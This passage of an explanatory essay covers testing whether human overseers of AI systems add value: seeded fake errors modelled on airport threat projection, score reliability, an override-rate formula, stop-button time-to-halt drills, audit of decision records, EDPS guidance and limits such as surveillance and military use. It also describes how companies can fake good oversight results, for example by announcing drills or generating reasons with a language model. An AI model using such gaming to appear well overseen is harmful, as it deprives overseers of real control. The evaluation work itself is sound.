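The researchers studied how many fake threats a screener must see before the score reflects the screener's performance and not just luck. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance. About 100 fake threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners found fewer than 90% of them on average. That is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a poor score has consequences for the person, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which required an average of 214 fake threats,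 and ideally 0.9, which required 481. So 60 seeded errors can show that the parcel manager catches almost nothing, but they are too few to decide which of two fairly good managers deserves a bonus.

Screeners who found more of the fake threats also did better in covert tests with real objects. In 1,184 of these tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage, and screeners found 79% of them. They found a larger share of the fake threats, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the images.

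After finding a fake threat, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real knife. The researchers warn that screeners who only ever encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system has not inserted one, so they recommend covert tests as well.

### Added value

An overseer can catch a fair number of errors and still make the overall result worse. To test for this, the company draws a random sample of cases and asks independent experts to decide the right answer in each without seeing what the system or the overseer decided. It then counts the errors in the system's outputs and in the final decisions. If the final decisions contain at least as many errors as the system's outputs, the overseer has not improved accuracy.

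According to the formula for the override rate, an overseer reduces the number of errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f.

With c = 20% and f = 1%, this holds only while the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. Suppose the software maker releases a better version with an error rate of 1%. In 1,000 outputs, the same overseer catches 2 of the 10 errors and adds 9.9 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to 17.9. Although the overseer performs as before, the company should now change the job or find someone who makes fewer mistaken overrides.

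Research on people working with AI suggests that this is a realistic concern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in an earlier analysis by the same researchers, the combination did worse by 0.54 when the AI was stronger and better by 0.46 when the human was. The results varied widely between experiments, and in many of the tasks people used AI as an assistant rather than supervising it.

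A company can therefore make its overseers look good by choosing the wrong comparison. It may truthfully say that its managers make better decisions with the software than without it, even if the software would do better alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses "synergy" to mean that people and AI together outperform either alone, and treats this as the most demanding form of effective oversight. A human-in-control clause need not always require it. If the 10 errors that the overseer catches are wrongful suspensions, and the 9.5 new ones only delay a shift change by a day, the review is worthwhile even though the total number of errors hardly changes. The company should decide how much each type of error matters before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can choose the weights that make its process look best.

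It can also calculate how much review time is needed to avoid one error, an approach similar to one that Lijo proposes for judging AI tools. Suppose 5% of the parcel company's 400 proposals are wrong, and careful managers catch 80% of these errors while mistakenly overriding 1% of the correct proposals. They would remove 16 errors and add 3.8, so their 40 hours of work would avoid a net 12.2 errors, at about 200 minutes each. The review is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the courier and the company more than 200 minutes of a manager's time, as wrongly closing an account almost certainly does.

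### Stopping

A stop button is useful only if someone can press it before the harm happens. The test compares the time to harm with the time to halt, which runs from the start of a fault until the system has stopped safely. The time to halt includes noticing the fault and deciding what to do, which usually take much longer than pressing the button.

Suppose a faulty update makes the parcel company's software treat all sick couriers as absent. The software proposes suspensions at six in the morning, the manager approves them by ten, and the accounts close at noon. The first complaint doesn't reach anyone who can stop the system until three in the afternoon. The company fails the test because that is three hours too late, however fast the stop button works. It could pass without faster staff by delaying every suspension by two days.

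*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes regular drills with a record of how long each halt takes. For actions too fast for a person to approve, an accountable person would set limits in advance, and the machine could do only things that the organisation can undo in time. Blocking a suspicious login for ten minutes might qualify, but driving the test car in Arizona would not, because nobody can undo a fatal collision.

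The EDPS checklist includes whether organisations measure operators' average reaction time. A single slow reaction can cause an accident, so the slowest drills deserve more attention than the average. Companies can make their results look better by announcing drills in advance or by starting the clock when somebody presses the button. An unannounced drill at four in the morning would be more informative.

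### Traceability

Good records let an outsider work out what the overseer saw, what they decided and why. An auditor can test this by giving an outsider a sample of records and counting how many decisions that person can reconstruct. The EDPS suggests sampling, for example, 10% of the logs and including different types of outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the overseer agreed with the system, where rubber-stamping is most likely. The company fails the test if the reasons are missing or are identical for hundreds of different cases.

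This test is probably the easiest to cheat on. The company can add a menu with the option "evidence reviewed", or have a language model write 400 different reasons in a few minutes. An auditor should look for facts missing from the system's output, such as "called the depot, courier in hospital", and check whether the overseer wrote the reason before the decision took effect.

More detailed records do not necessarily improve decisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers had to copy an extra figure into their audit record. Over 288 cases, one model's number of optimal answers fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34. People may respond differently, but a company that introduces a longer form should measure whether its overseers catch more errors.

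### How far regulators have taken this up

The EDPS paper lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need the means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit their role. The EDPS recommends independent audits of how much operators depend on a system, and cites airports' use of fake threats as a way to keep operators alert. It also calls for standard measures of oversight performance, which do not yet exist.

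The EDPS's 2026 checklist lists the error detection rate and the override frequency as possible performance indicators, and includes a question about whether institutions regularly inject artificial anomalies. But the EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, so an institution that leaves it blank has not necessarily broken any rule.

Because experiments are costly, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment only if the results are unclear. At the parcel company, an inspector could do the time calculation in a minute and would hardly need to plant errors. Planting errors would be more useful at a company whose reviewers appear to have enough time, information and authority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives measurements for several of these conditions, but its author has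 not tried them in a real organisation.

### When the tests are hard to use

Some decisions have no known right answer. A hospital record can settle whether the courier was ill, but no one can observe how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Experts can also disagree, and *Beyond accuracy* acknowledges that the human labels it measured its AI against may sometimes be wrong. Planting an error in a verified case partly avoids this problem, because the tester only has to know that the altered version is wrong. However, this measures how well overseers catch errors that somebody thought to plant, and a system's real errors may be stranger or harder to see.

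Seeded errors can also hurt people. If the parcel manager approves a fake suspension of a real courier, the company must keep that courier's account open. It could test with an invented courier instead, or block the decision after the manager clicks. The EDPS accepts artificial anomalies only where they neither affect individuals nor impair the operators' work. Even harmless tests take time. Adding fake cases to the 400 proposals at the airport's rate of about 3% would mean 12 more reviews, or 72 minutes at six minutes each. In an emergency department, that time might be better spent on patients.

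The tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. They produce a score for each overseer, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. An employer could use the scores to blame individuals for a badly designed job. Starting with results for the whole team would be fairer, because if everyone misses most of the errors, the workload or the screen is a more likely cause than laziness. German works councils could use their near-veto over monitoring technology to insist on this. Employers also have little reason to monitor overseers' bodies. Dissanayake and colleagues found that physiological measurements of the programmers in their experiment were of limited use as a general sign of good oversight.

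These tests are hardest to apply to weapons. A company can ask a second person to decide a courier's case again, but a commander cannot repeat a strike under the same conditions. The explosion may destroy the evidence of who was there. If the commander refuses a target, nobody may ever learn whether the recommendation was right, so neither e nor f can be measured properly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves physical systems with irreversible actions to a separate analysis.

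Armed forces can test oversight in simulations. They could give officers false target recommendations during exercises, or ask a commander to approve a drone mission over an area with a clinic that appears on only one of the maps. This would show whether officers look for independent evidence, at least outside combat. It would also work for weapons that nobody supervises after launch, because the test is of the person who approves the mission. But an exercise cannot fully reproduce fear, exhaustion or an enemy who is trying to deceive the system, so officers who check carefully in an exercise might stop doing so within the first week of a war.
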